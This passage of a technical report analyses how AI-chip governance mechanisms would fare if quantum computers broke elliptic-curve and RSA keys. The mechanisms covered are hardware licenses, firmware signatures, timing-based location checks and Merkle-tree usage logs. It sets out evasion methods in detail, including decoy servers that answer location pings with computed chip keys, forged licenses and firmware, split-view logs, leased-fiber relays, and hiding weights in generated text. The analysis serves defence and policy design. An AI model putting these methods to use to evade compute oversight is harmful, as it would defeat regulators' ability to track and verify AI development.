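Every other mechanism that runs in replaceable firmware has the same weakness. An attacker who forged a firmware signature could rewrite the meter that counts operations, the limit on cluster size, the code that saves snapshots for a usage log or the code that responds to a landmark. Attestation could reveal the change only if the attestation keys were still safe and somebody requested a report, which nobody would do for a smuggled chip in an undeclared data center.

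In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) recommend that signatures on firmware updates "ideally" be quantum-resistant, and cite work by the company zeroRISC on a quantum-secure startup check. They also publish code for approving updates jointly. The code hashes the new firmware with SHA-256, counts the valid signatures from different authorized parties, and accepts the update once the count reaches a set number.

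Their design also lets an update change who may approve later updates. This would be useful in a treaty whose membership changes, but it would make a single forgery much more damaging. An attacker who forged enough signatures once could install a new list of approvers containing only the attacker's own key. The legitimate authorities could then no longer update the chip, even if they had moved to post-quantum signatures in the meantime.

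A forger might also be able to shut down other people's chips. Petrie and Aarne's licenses specify the oldest firmware version a chip may run, so that owners cannot ignore updates indefinitely. If an attacker got a forged license requiring a nonexistent version onto a rival's chip, the chip would stop.

The security blocks in the 2025 design avoid the firmware problem because the license check is a fixed circuit. Firmware only carries nonces and licenses to and from the block, and Petrie treats everything outside the block as untrusted. Forged firmware could stop the chip by failing to deliver licenses, but it could not add to a block's allowance. A symmetric check in a fixed circuit would therefore withstand both forged licenses and forged firmware updates.

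### Joint signatures, separate keys and short licenses

Petrie proposes several protections in case someone steals the authorizer's private key. One is to require multiple authorizers to sign each license, so that a thief would have to break into several separately guarded institutions. Joint signing adds little protection against a quantum computer if every signer uses elliptic-curve cryptography.

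Adding a post-quantum signer helps only if the attacker can't get enough signatures without it. Under a two-out-of-three rule with one hash-based signer, the attacker forges the other two signatures. If *k* out of *n* parties must sign, at least *n* − *k* + 1 of them need post-quantum keys, which is two in this example. The rule could instead require the hash-based signature.

The authorizers could also hold shares of a single private key and use them to produce one ordinary signature. *Resourced Authority* suggests a threshold of representatives as one possible holder of the license-signing key. If they shared an elliptic-curve key, the chip would check only one public key, and an attacker who could break elliptic-curve cryptography could compute the private key from it without obtaining any shares.

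Using a different key for each batch of chips limits the damage if one key is stolen. An attacker with a quantum computer would need one computation per batch to break the keys. If a manufacturer divided a million chips into 100 batches, unlocking all of them would take 100 computations, but a smuggler whose 10,000 chips came from the same batch would need only one.

Much smaller batches would be difficult in Petrie's design because the manufacturer prints the key into the silicon, and changing the key means changing the printing mask. The manufacturer could instead write a separate key into each chip afterward, and the forger would then have to attack licenses chip by chip, as with identity keys. Petrie prefers the printed key because writing keys later leaves more room for mistakes and sabotage.

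Short licenses limit how long a chip keeps working after the authorizer stops renewing them. Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner with a three-month license can ignore a firmware update for three months. Shortening the license does nothing against a forger, who can sign a new one whenever the old one expires. The 24-hour certificates in Nvidia's cloud service give more protection because they limit the life of the signing key, whereas the key that signs a one-day license can last as long as the chip.

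### Mixing different kinds of block

Petrie's 2025 paper lists quantum forgery among the possible attacks and recommends putting several kinds of security block in each chip. Some would use quantum-resistant public-key signatures, and others would use AES-256 with a secret shared between the block and the authorizer. A third kind would use no cryptography. Instead, the block and the authorizer would share a long list of random bits, and a valid license would have to contain the bits at the positions the nonce specified. Each license reveals part of the list, so Petrie suggests issuing these licenses monthly instead of daily.

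This is the best of Petrie's replies, because the chip needs all its essential functions at once. A forger who satisfies every ECDSA block still has a chip whose other functions are switched off. But the resistant blocks must control functions that every useful workload needs. Petrie recommends auditing the chip's layout to confirm that every path for data or computation passes through several blocks. To check protection against forgery, the auditors would have to count only the resistant ones.

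A forger with a quantum computer would still bypass much of the physical protection. If 9,900 of a chip's 10,000 blocks used ECDSA and 100 used AES, the forger would have to tamper with 100 circuits instead of 10,000. Petrie does not say what the proportions should be.

The AES and keyless blocks also contain secrets, so attackers have a reason to read the chip's memory with a probe. If every block has a different secret, extracting one does not unlock the rest. But the authorizer must then keep a copy of every secret, and anyone who stole that database could license every chip listed in it.

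Blocks using post-quantum public-key signatures would not need to store secrets. Petrie estimates that ECDSA fits in about 9,000 logic gates but gives no figure for a quantum-resistant alternative. If each chip has 1,000 blocks and each block needs two licenses a day, as he assumes, the authorizer would have to produce 2 billion signatures a day for a million chips. That volume is a problem for stateful hash-based schemes because each key can sign only a fixed number of messages.

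### A key that nobody can change

Fixing the public key in the circuit prevents an attacker from overwriting it without physically editing each block, but it also prevents the authorizer from replacing it. Once someone has computed the matching private key, the authorizer can stop signing licenses, but this shuts down lawful owners' chips while the forger's keep running. If it continues signing, everyone's chips run and the license no longer controls anything. Unless other kinds of block still work, the only remedy left is to find the chips and remove them.

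In the firmware design, the manufacturer could use an update to replace the regulator's key with an ML-DSA key, then raise the minimum version number. But the code that checks firmware at startup is permanent. If it accepts RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, an attacker can sign another firmware file with an even higher version number and remove the new key. According to the product brief, the H100's startup check supports key revocation, which lets Nvidia retire a compromised signing key. Revocation would not help if the replacement were also an RSA or elliptic-curve key, because the attacker could compute its private key too.

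A hash-based signature is the safest choice for a key that has to last as long as the chip, because it depends on neither elliptic curves nor lattices. The circuit could also require a hybrid signature.

### Prototypes in late 2026

Neither of Petrie's papers reports a prototype. In April 2026, Ansari found no working prototype of any on-chip metering design, including Petrie's blocks. Ansari considers the H100's existing performance counters the cheapest starting point for a meter, but also the weakest against a determined owner, because they are accessible through firmware and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

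*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) gave the end of 2025 as a hoped-for date for convincing prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention one existing device, which measures a chip's power consumption in fine detail. It could help check what a chip has been doing, but it does not test whether a license can stop the chip. The closest commercial equivalent they describe is Intel's Management Engine, a small processor inside many Intel chips that supports theft protection and the licensing of particular features.

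Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool verifies chips' identity and location and already covers more than 100,000 chips. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use it. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* describes audits and site visits but no license that a chip needs to run.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new governance hardware to all the leading AI chips would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers began in 2027, the new designs would be ready between 2028 and 2031. Petrie's calculations assume five years of licenses per chip, so even the first chips sold would check licenses against the same fixed key until sometime between 2033 and 2036.

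## What timing measurements still prove about a chip's location

A usage license is only a message, so an attacker who can forge its signature gets everything the license grants. A location check also depends on how long a reply takes to travel, which no key can change. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) separates the timing measurement, which limits how far away the responder can be, from the cryptography, which shows which chip is responding.

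IAPS prefers timing to GPS because researchers have faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment and because real signals often don't reach chips inside a data center.

### From a delay to a distance

The landmark sends the chip a nonce and times the signed reply. Nobody can predict the nonce, so the responder cannot have answered before receiving it.

Light travels 300 kilometers per millisecond in a vacuum. The signal has to travel out and back, so each millisecond of round trip allows a distance of at most 150 kilometers, or about 100 in optical fiber, where light is about a third slower. A reply that takes 6 milliseconds therefore comes from within 900 kilometers, or within 600 if the signal traveled through fiber all the way. If the chip spent some of that time signing, it is even closer.

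Each landmark's limit is a circle on the map, and the responder must be inside all of the circles. Suppose a second landmark, 1,000 kilometers from the first, gets its reply in 2 milliseconds. The responder must then be within 300 kilometers of the second landmark and 900 kilometers of the first, in the area where the two circles overlap.

IAPS illustrates the method with real network delays from Osaka. A signal takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach Tokyo one way. At fiber speed it can travel at most 933 kilometers in that time, so a chip with that delay could not be in China. A signal to Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, long enough to travel 4,848 kilometers, so a landmark in Osaka could not show that a chip with that delay was outside China.

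The result depends on how fast the regulator assumes signals travel. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the Tokyo reply would show only that the chip is within 1,400 kilometers of the landmark. That range just reaches Shanghai, so the regulator could no longer use the landmark to clear an honest chip in Tokyo. IAPS estimates that a regulator using the vacuum limit might fail to clear honest chips more than half the time.

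Only a fast reply is good evidence of location, because internet traffic often takes indirect routes. IAPS found that a round trip from Seoul to Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. An owner can also delay replies on purpose, but that only enlarges the area where the chip could be. A regulator looking for smuggled chips can treat a slow reply as a failure to prove location and investigate.

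Deliberate delay is more useful against systems that try to estimate a device's exact location. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment by Gill and colleagues in which added delays moved the estimate by up to 1,000 kilometers, with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

### The decoy attack

If RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are broken, a fast reply still proves that something within a certain distance answered, but it no longer proves that a particular chip did.

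Suppose a company registers 10,000 H100s at a data center in Kuala Lumpur and then ships them to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away. Without the chips' private keys, a machine left in Kuala Lumpur would have to forward each nonce to Shenzhen and wait for the signed reply. The round trip would add at least 17 milliseconds, however good the connection.

An owner who had computed the identity keys could put all 10,000 of them on one ordinary server in Kuala Lumpur. The server would sign each nonce immediately, and its timing would be correct because it is in Kuala Lumpur. Adding more landmarks would only locate the server more precisely. Checking against a register of genuine public keys would not expose it either, because its signatures would match keys on the register.

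The attack violates a condition set in an undated design document, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which has the same title as IAPS's report. Most AI chips cannot run the location protocol themselves, according to the document, so an ordinary processor must pass their messages to the landmarks. The document requires that this processor only relay signed messages and never copy the chip's credentials. Petrie told AI Frontiers (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025) that Nvidia's secret key is on the chip and difficult to remove. But an attacker with a quantum computer could compute the key from the public certificate without removing it from the chip.

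An attacker could also target the landmarks' keys. In the same design document, landmarks sign their distance estimates and share them, so an attacker who computed their keys could forge the estimates without setting up a decoy. IAPS cites a study in which controlling a third of the landmarks moved the apparent location by about 700 kilometers. The landmarks' keys are easier to replace than the chips' keys because the landmarks are ordinary servers, whose operator can switch them to post-quantum signatures or shared secrets.

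To expose a decoy, a landmark would need evidence that doesn't depend on the computed key, such as a fingerprint of the chip's circuits or a secret the chip shares with the verifier.

### How well timing works on the internet

Two research teams measured how often timing gives the wrong location. In *CPV*, Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot (2015) tested Client Presence Verification, which checks whether a computer is inside a triangle formed by three servers. Each server sends the computer a signed timestamp. The computer forwards it to all three servers, which calculate the delays from the arrival times.

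The servers then treat the delays as lengths and compare areas. Lines from a point inside a triangle to its corners divide it into three smaller triangles, whose areas add up to the area of the whole. If the point is outside, the three areas add up to more.

Abdou and colleagues used 80 computers in the United States and Canada to test 146 true location claims and 2,301 false ones, with 600 rounds of measurement for each. Half of the false claims came from computers less than 700 kilometers outside the triangle.

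*BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for blockchain networks, whose members may earn rewards for being in particular places. The system's landmarks first measure delays to one another and record the greatest distance observed for each delay. They use these records to calculate how far a computer could be from its claimed location. If this distance exceeds a chosen limit, the system rejects the claim.

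The researchers tested true claims of being in the United States from 450 devices and false ones from 206 devices in Mexico, Canada, Puerto Rico and Cuba.

| Test | True claims rejected | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Abdou and colleagues, all claims | 13% | 7% |
| Abdou and colleagues, without true claims near a triangle's edge | 2% | 1% |
| Sheng and colleagues, 22 landmarks, 1,000 km limit | 20% | 0% |
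| Sheng and colleagues, 37 landmarks, 1,000 km limit | 15% | 0% |
| Sheng and colleagues, 450 landmarks, 1,000 km limit | 5% | 0% |
| Sheng and colleagues, 450 landmarks, 1,500 km limit | 2% | 10% |

These error rates would be tolerable for choosing which chips to investigate, especially if the regulator repeated the test over several days, but too high for shutting chips down automatically.

In both teams' tests, the false claimants did little to deceive the measurements. Abdou and colleagues used computers that followed the protocol correctly but were outside the region they claimed to be in. The researchers argue from geometry that adding delay cannot make an outside computer appear to be inside, but they did not test this. Sheng and colleagues used devices from the RIPE Atlas measurement network. These devices could not run the team's software, so the landmarks sent them ordinary pings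 and received unsigned replies.

In the only active evasion that Sheng and colleagues tested, eight devices in Europe and South America sent their traffic through relay servers (VPNs) in Virginia or Texas. The detour made them easier to catch. Without a relay, the system calculated that the devices could be at least 5,000 kilometers from where they claimed to be. With a relay, that distance rose above 9,000 kilometers in the worst cases. This result does not apply to a decoy that answers from the claimed location, because its replies take no detour. Sheng and colleagues' security argument explicitly assumes that nobody can forge a signature.

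In Client Presence Verification, the computer being tested signs nothing, so the method shows only that some device is inside the triangle. The servers also use signed timestamps to work out when each message was sent. An attacker who had computed a server's key could sign a timestamp a few milliseconds later than the real one, making a distant computer look closer. The servers can prevent this by keeping their own record of when they sent each nonce.

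Much less evidence is available for AI chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions a successful demonstration on H100s, with landmarks on Google's cloud, but gives no error rates and describes no attempt to deceive the system. Eastland says in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (2026) that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can track chips' locations for US government audits, but doesn't report how accurate the software is or whether anyone has tested it against a dishonest owner.

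### Private cables and radio links

An owner without the chip's key can still cheat by relaying messages over a connection faster than the regulator expects. In Sheng and colleagues' measurements, a delay of 30 milliseconds corresponded to distances of about 400 to 1,500 kilometers. A signal could travel nearly 3,000 kilometers and back in the same time over a direct fiber cable. A chip that far away could therefore pass for one within 1,500 kilometers.

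IAPS estimates that leasing a strand of unused fiber costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, which would not deter a large smuggling operation. IAPS found no calculations of how much an attacker could gain by leasing fiber.

Regulators can block this attack by using the theoretical speed of light in fiber instead of a curve based on ordinary traffic, but fewer honest owners would pass. With 450 landmarks, Sheng and colleagues could place 95% of honest owners' devices within 1,000 kilometers of their claimed location using the curve, but only 67% using the fiber limit. A radio or laser link could carry signals faster than the fiber limit, since light travels faster through air and space than through glass, but no relay can exceed the speed of light in a vacuum.

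### Timing first, authentication afterward

If a chip takes 10 milliseconds to sign a nonce, the radius of the landmark's circle grows by 1,500 kilometers. This could become a problem if the chip switches to a slower post-quantum signature. Distance-bounding protocols avoid this problem by timing a quick exchange of random bits and doing the slow cryptography afterward.

Stefan Brands and David Chaum published the original version in 1993. The chip picks a list of secret bits and sends the landmark a hash that commits the chip to those bits. The landmark then sends random bits, one at a time. The chip returns each one unchanged if its next secret bit is 0, or flipped if it is 1, and the landmark times each answer. At the end, the chip reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the exchange, with no time limit.

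The chip cannot answer early because each answer depends on the bit it has just received. A relay near the landmark could guess instead of waiting for the distant chip, but each guess has a 50% chance of being right, so the chance of guessing all 20 rounds correctly is about one in a million.

Only the final signature identifies the chip. If it uses an elliptic curve, a decoy that has the chip's computed private key can choose its own secret bits, answer on time and sign the record. A hash-based signature stops the decoy, and its longer signing time doesn't affect the measured distance.

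Gerhard Hancke and Markus Kuhn's 2005 protocol for contactless cards needs only a shared secret, with no signature at the end. The card and the reader each hash the secret with fresh nonces to produce the same two rows of bits. In each round, the reader sends a 0 or a 1, and the card replies with the next bit from the corresponding row.

This version needs more rounds because a relay could query the card in advance and learn one of the two possible answers for each round. Half the time, that would be the answer the reader requests. Otherwise the relay would have to guess, so it would succeed in 75% of rounds. Reducing its overall chance of success to one in a million takes 48 rounds.

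Contactless systems send single bits because they measure distances in meters, and even a short message would take too long. A landmark that measures to the nearest millisecond could put all the bits in one packet. If it shared a secret with the chip, the chip could more simply return the nonce with a MAC. A chip can compute a MAC in microseconds, and each microsecond adds only 150 meters to the distance limit.

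Both shared-secret methods would withstand an attacker with a quantum computer, because there is no public key from which to compute the secret. But the chip and the verifier could not safely agree on the secret through an ordinary Diffie-Hellman exchange. The verifier could also impersonate the chip, because both hold the same secret.

### What an accomplice can still do

An owner can defeat either distance-bounding protocol if the chip cooperates. In Hancke and Kuhn's version, just before the test, the distant chip could send both rows of bits to an accomplice beside the landmark. The accomplice would answer every round on time without learning the long-term secret. In Brands and Chaum's version, the chip could give the accomplice its secret bits in advance and sign the record afterward. A hash-based signature would not prevent this, because the genuine chip would produce the signature.

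A chip running its approved firmware would not release the bits, but firmware with a forged signature could. A quantum-resistant location check therefore also needs quantum-resistant firmware signatures, or a fixed circuit that prevents the firmware from accessing the bits.

An accomplice can also bring the chip back for the next test if the owner knows when it is due. Frequent tests at random times would make this impractical, but the regulator would still need rules for chips that are switched off or in transit.

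### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require exporters to track advanced AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on May 9, 2025, and AI Frontiers reports that four House members from both parties introduced a companion bill six days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026, but Congress had not yet passed it. Eastland, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, and that the last senator they needed approved it on December 3. Congress had not yet released the final text.

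*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post, quotes the central requirement of the committee's version of the bill. Within one year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require covered chips sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that makes it possible to check reliably whether someone has illegally diverted them to a country of concern. The 2025 version allowed only 180 days, according to Transformer.

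The Chip Security Act does not require timing measurements. The possible mechanisms include facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based location signals (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026), and Rehman notes that the Commerce Department would choose among them. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about chip diversion, and the department would have to study further safeguards (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*).

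The department's choice of techniques determines whether the tracking would withstand a quantum computer. The quoted provision calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. For ping-based checks, that favors the elliptic-curve keys already in Nvidia's chips, which would leave the checks open to decoys. The provision still allows the department to ask for post-quantum signatures on new chips.

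In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in an interview relayed by Newsroom America that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

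An inspector would notice a decoy immediately, because they would find one server instead of thousands of AI chips. But Rehman points out that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits and does not require them to be random or at short notice. With enough warning, an owner could borrow chips for the visit, much as the Malaysian shell company filled a data center before shipping its chips to China.

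## What security proofs still guarantee about usage logs

An inspection shows which chips are in a data center on one day, while a usage log should show what those chips did in the months before. Cryptographers have proved what such logs guarantee. Each proof specifies the cryptography it relies on, so we can tell which guarantees would survive a quantum computer.

### What the log would contain

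*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives the full design for the log of weight snapshots. The firmware pauses the chip at random moments to take each snapshot, because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The log stores only the snapshot's hash. The owner keeps the weights, along with a record of the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

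For each hash that inspectors find on a sampled chip, the owner must produce the matching weights and a training history that leads to them. A computer cluster that both sides trust then reruns short stretches of that history.

Shavit calculates how many chips the inspectors would have to check. If an owner has 100,000 H100s and each saves a snapshot every ten days on average, checking 771 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations within 30 days of its end. A run 13 times larger would occupy more chips, so 60 checks a year would be enough.

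The chip can store the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, it can sign the hash, send it to a server the inspectors trust, and wait for an acknowledgment before resuming work.

Newer designs record more. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, fingerprint the weights at every training step. A program on the trainer's own computer reruns randomly selected steps and signs the results into the log. Training a 2-billion-parameter model took at most 19% longer with this logging. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose hashing all data that enters or leaves a data center, so that inspectors can later ask the owner to account for any of it.

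### From a chain to a tree

The simplest way to protect a list of records is a hash chain. The operator hashes record 1, then hashes the result together with record 2, and so on. The last hash depends on every record, so saving it protects the whole list. But checking an old record means recomputing every link after it, and *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* notes that the record that matters may be years old, with billions of entries after it.

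A Merkle tree avoids most of this work. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, specify one for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that list websites' certificates so that a site's owner can spot a fraudulent one. Their example has seven records. If *H*<sub>4</sub> is the hash of record 4, and *H*<sub>34</sub> is the hash of *H*<sub>3</sub> and *H*<sub>4</sub> together, the operator hashes the records one by one and then computes:

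*H*<sub>12</sub>, *H*<sub>34</sub> and *H*<sub>56</sub> from neighboring pairs

*H*<sub>1234</sub> from *H*<sub>12</sub> and *H*<sub>34</sub>

*H*<sub>567</sub> from *H*<sub>56</sub> and *H*<sub>7</sub>

the top hash from *H*<sub>1234</sub> and *H*<sub>567</sub>

An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the log. For record 4, the operator supplies *H*<sub>3</sub>, *H*<sub>12</sub> and *H*<sub>567</sub>. The inspector hashes record 4 to get *H*<sub>4</sub>, combines it with *H*<sub>3</sub> to get *H*<sub>34</sub>, combines that with *H*<sub>12</sub> to get *H*<sub>1234</sub>, and combines that with *H*<sub>567</sub>. If the result equals the top hash, record 4 is in the log.

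A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the inspector saved the top hash when the log had six records. The log now has seven, and the operator supplies *H*<sub>1234</sub>, *H*<sub>56</sub> and *H*<sub>7</sub>. The inspector combines the first two and checks that the result is the old top hash. The inspector then combines *H*<sub>56</sub> with *H*<sub>7</sub>, combines *H*<sub>1234</sub> with the result, and checks that this gives the new top hash. Both calculations use the same *H*<sub>1234</sub> and *H*<sub>56</sub>, so the first six records have not changed.

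The proofs stay short even for very large logs. A million chips reporting every hour for five years would produce about 4.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> records. That number lies between 2<sup>35</sup> and 2<sup>36</sup>, so an inclusion proof needs at most 36 hashes, or 1,152 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A consistency proof needs at most 37 hashes. At Shavit's rate of one snapshot every ten days, the log would have 1/240 as many records, but an inclusion proof would still need up to 28 hashes.

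The log could also keep up with the chips. A million chips reporting hourly would send about 278 records a second, and Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* reports a measured rate of more than 1,750 a second for a similar tree.

### Why nobody can change a record under a saved hash

To replace record 4 with a false version without changing the top hash, an owner would need an inclusion proof for the false record that ends at the same top hash as the true record's proof. The last step of each proof combines two values to produce that hash. If the two proofs combine different values, the owner has found two inputs with the same hash, which cryptographers call a collision. If the values are the same, both proofs contain the same *H*<sub>1234</sub>, and the same reasoning applies one level down. Because the two records differ, there must be a collision at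 some level.

Forging a record is easier for an attacker who can plan ahead. An owner who controls what goes into a record could look for two versions with the same hash, log the innocent one and produce the other later. Someone who wants to alter a record that an honest chip has already written must find a different record with the same hash (a second preimage), which is much harder.

In *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency*, Dowling, Günther and colleagues proved three guarantees that hold if hash collisions are hard to find. A log operator cannot present two different lists of records for the same top hash, prove that a list contains a record it lacks, or remove a record between two top hashes that a consistency proof connects.

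In all three proofs, the attacker picks the operator's key pair and so already has the private key. Computing that key with a quantum computer gives the attacker nothing new, so the guarantees hold as long as the hash function remains secure.

### Quantum attacks on hash functions

Grover's search would need about 2<sup>128</sup> steps to find a second preimage for one SHA-256 hash, about as many as to invert it. An attacker willing to alter any of the log's 4.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> records would need to match only one of their hashes, which lowers the number of steps to about 2<sup>110</sup> at best. At a billion steps a second, 2<sup>110</sup> steps would take about 40 million billion years.

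Collisions are easier to find. An ordinary computer needs about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, and a quantum method that Gilles Brassard, Peter Høyer and Alain Tapp published in 1997 needs about 2<sup>85</sup>. It hashes 2<sup>85</sup> inputs, stores the results in a table, and uses Grover's search to find another input whose hash matches any entry. At 32 bytes an entry, the table would fill more than a trillion petabytes, and the quantum computer would have to search all of it at once. Daniel Bernstein argued in 2009 that the same amount of ordinary computer hardware would find a collision at least as quickly.

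These attacks treat the hash function as a black box. Nobody knows of a pattern in SHA-256 like the one Shor's algorithm exploits in RSA. An operator who wants a larger security margin can switch to SHA-384, which lengthens the inclusion proof to 1,728 bytes.

### False entries under a real chip's name

Logs also use signatures. The chip signs each entry to show where it came from, and the operator signs the top hash to show which log is official.

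An attacker who computes a chip's key can forge log entries from that chip. For example, an owner who uses a registered chip for a forbidden training run and controls the network can discard the chip's genuine messages and send the server signed hashes from a permitted run. In Shavit's design, the chip would then stop and wait for an acknowledgment. If the server signs its acknowledgments with an elliptic-curve key, the owner can forge those too.

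Storing the hashes on the chip avoids this problem because inspectors read them directly from the chip. This fails if the owner can also forge a firmware signature and replace the code that writes the hashes.

Liu and Sharma's log depends more heavily on signatures, because the program that signs it also runs the checks. A trainer who forged the program's signatures could record successful reruns that never took place. Liu and Sharma explicitly assume that the trainer cannot forge signatures.

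Forgers could also frame honest owners. Shavit treats an owner's refusal to cooperate with the checks as a sign of guilt. An outsider who had computed a chip's key could forge a log entry from that chip containing the hash of random data, and the owner would have no weights that matched the hash.

The log's operator faces a similar risk. In Certificate Transparency, the operator answers each submission with a signed promise to include it by a deadline. Dowling and colleagues prove that nobody can frame an honest operator for breaking a promise, but this fourth proof requires unforgeable signatures as well as a secure hash function. An accuser who had the operator's signing key could fabricate a promise about a record the operator had never seen.

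### Different logs for different inspectors

An attacker who computes the operator's key can sign tree heads for a log of their own. They could then present a split view, showing one inspector a log that includes a certain training run and another inspector a log that omits it. Both versions would have valid inclusion and consistency proofs.

A dishonest operator doesn't need a quantum computer to create a split view, because they already have the key. Laurie and colleagues therefore say that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. An earlier draft of their specification, *TRANS (Public Notary Transparency)*, was more optimistic because users can detect a split view by comparing top hashes, although nothing in the log makes them do so.

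A quantum computer would extend this power to anyone who can intercept an inspector's connection. It would also give a dishonest operator an excuse. Two conflicting heads with the operator's signature normally prove that the operator cheated, but once other people can forge the signature, the operator can blame them.

The attacker still cannot change a record covered by a head that an inspector already holds without being detected. Suppose an inspector saves a head in 2027. In 2035, an attacker computes the operator's private key, deletes a record from 2026, rebuilds the tree and signs the new top hash. The signature is valid, but the attacker cannot produce a consistency proof from the saved head to the new one, so the inspector rejects the altered log. For this check, the inspector needs only the saved top hash and the number of records, about 40 bytes in total, and not the old signature.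 An inspector who first arrives in 2035 has no saved head and could accept a backdated log.

### Witnesses, print and rivals

Witnesses can help inspectors confirm they all see the same log. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) describes witnesses, which it calls cosigners, for a log of certificates used inside mobile networks. Each cosigner checks that the log's new head extends the last one it signed, and refuses to sign if records are missing or the log has split. A compromised operator then cannot issue valid certificates alone.

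If the witnesses sign with elliptic-curve keys, adding ten witnesses only raises the number of keys an attacker must break from one to eleven. The witnesses therefore need post-quantum signatures or a way to compare heads without signatures.

One such way is to print the hash in a newspaper. A SHA-256 hash is only 64 hexadecimal characters long, and a forger could not replace the copies in libraries around the world. But a printed hash protects only the records that came before it. If the operator publishes once a week, a forger could still rewrite records added since the last printing for anyone who had not saved a more recent head.

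Under a treaty, each government could give its rivals the top hashes of its log, which they would have good reason to keep and check. These hashes would not reveal the contents of the records. A government accused of rewriting its log could claim that the rival had altered its copy of a hash, but that claim would be harder to sustain if several governments that distrust one another held the same hash, or if both delegations had signed it on paper.

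Cankaya and colleagues' design prevents this kind of dispute physically, by sending the hashes to the inspectors through a dedicated optical fiber with a passive splitter that gives the owner a copy of the same signal. Both sides can record what passed and when, so authenticity can depend on the cable instead of a key. The design still needs testing in hardware and works only if someone monitors the building for other connections. Even then, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the owner of 200,000 chips could hide up to 40 megabits a second in the wording of AI-generated text, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

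The operator can also sign the heads with a hash-based signature. Outsiders could then no longer forge heads, and conflicting heads would again prove that the operator had cheated. A dishonest operator could still sign two conflicting heads, so inspectors would still have to compare them. Signing a head every hour would take only 43,800 signatures in five years, well within the capacity of a stateful scheme, but signing every chip's entries would be much harder.

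### Records that are false or missing

A log can perfectly preserve a false record. Crosby and Wallach assume that the clients submitting events are honest, but in chip governance the client is a chip whose owner may want to cheat. The same limit applies to two recent designs for hash-chained training records. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) states that passing its audit does not show that the logger was honest during training. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) says that its checks establish the integrity of the record but not that the training was carried out correctly.

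Inspectors can catch some false records by asking the owner to reproduce a random sample. According to Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1% of the records are false. The owner has to commit to the records before learning which ones the inspectors will choose. In *OVIG* (2026), a company that trains models for others publishes the top hash of a Merkle tree of its saved training states before it learns which stretches of training the auditors will check.

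Shavit suggests committing even earlier, by having chips log a hash of the planned data and settings before training starts. The owner then can't tailor a false history to the snapshots, because the chips haven't taken them yet. The commitment itself needs only a hash, so a quantum computer wouldn't undo it. But Shavit leaves open how to stop an owner from constructing a false history that passes the reruns, and notes that other researchers had already fooled an earlier version of the test.

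Missing records are a separate problem because, as Dowling and colleagues point out, cryptography cannot stop an operator from leaving out a record it promised to include. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes compute accounting, in which the recorded work has to add up to everything the owner's chips could have done. A thousand chips running continuously for 30 days provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the log covers only 650,000, the owner has to explain the other 70,000. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would use the same accounting to let a developer prove that it had not trained a model above a certain size.

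The sum is only as reliable as the entries in it. In O'Gara and colleagues' version, chips sign measurements of their own activity, so an owner who had computed the chips' keys could forge 70,000 hours of harmless work. Inspectors could expose work that was never done by asking to see the results, but if the owner exaggerated how long real work had taken, they would have to time the work themselves to catch it. The sum also omits any chips the inspectors do not know about.

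## Forging old compliance records after a key is broken

An inspector who has saved a log's top hash can tell whether anyone has changed the records beneath it. Much compliance evidence lacks this protection because it consists of separate signed documents, such as developers' statements, auditors' letters and chips' attestation reports. A signature on one of these is evidence only while nobody except the signer can produce it. Someone who computes the private key in 2034 can write a report, date it 2026 and sign it, and checking the signature will not reveal the forgery.

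### A statement disputed ten years later

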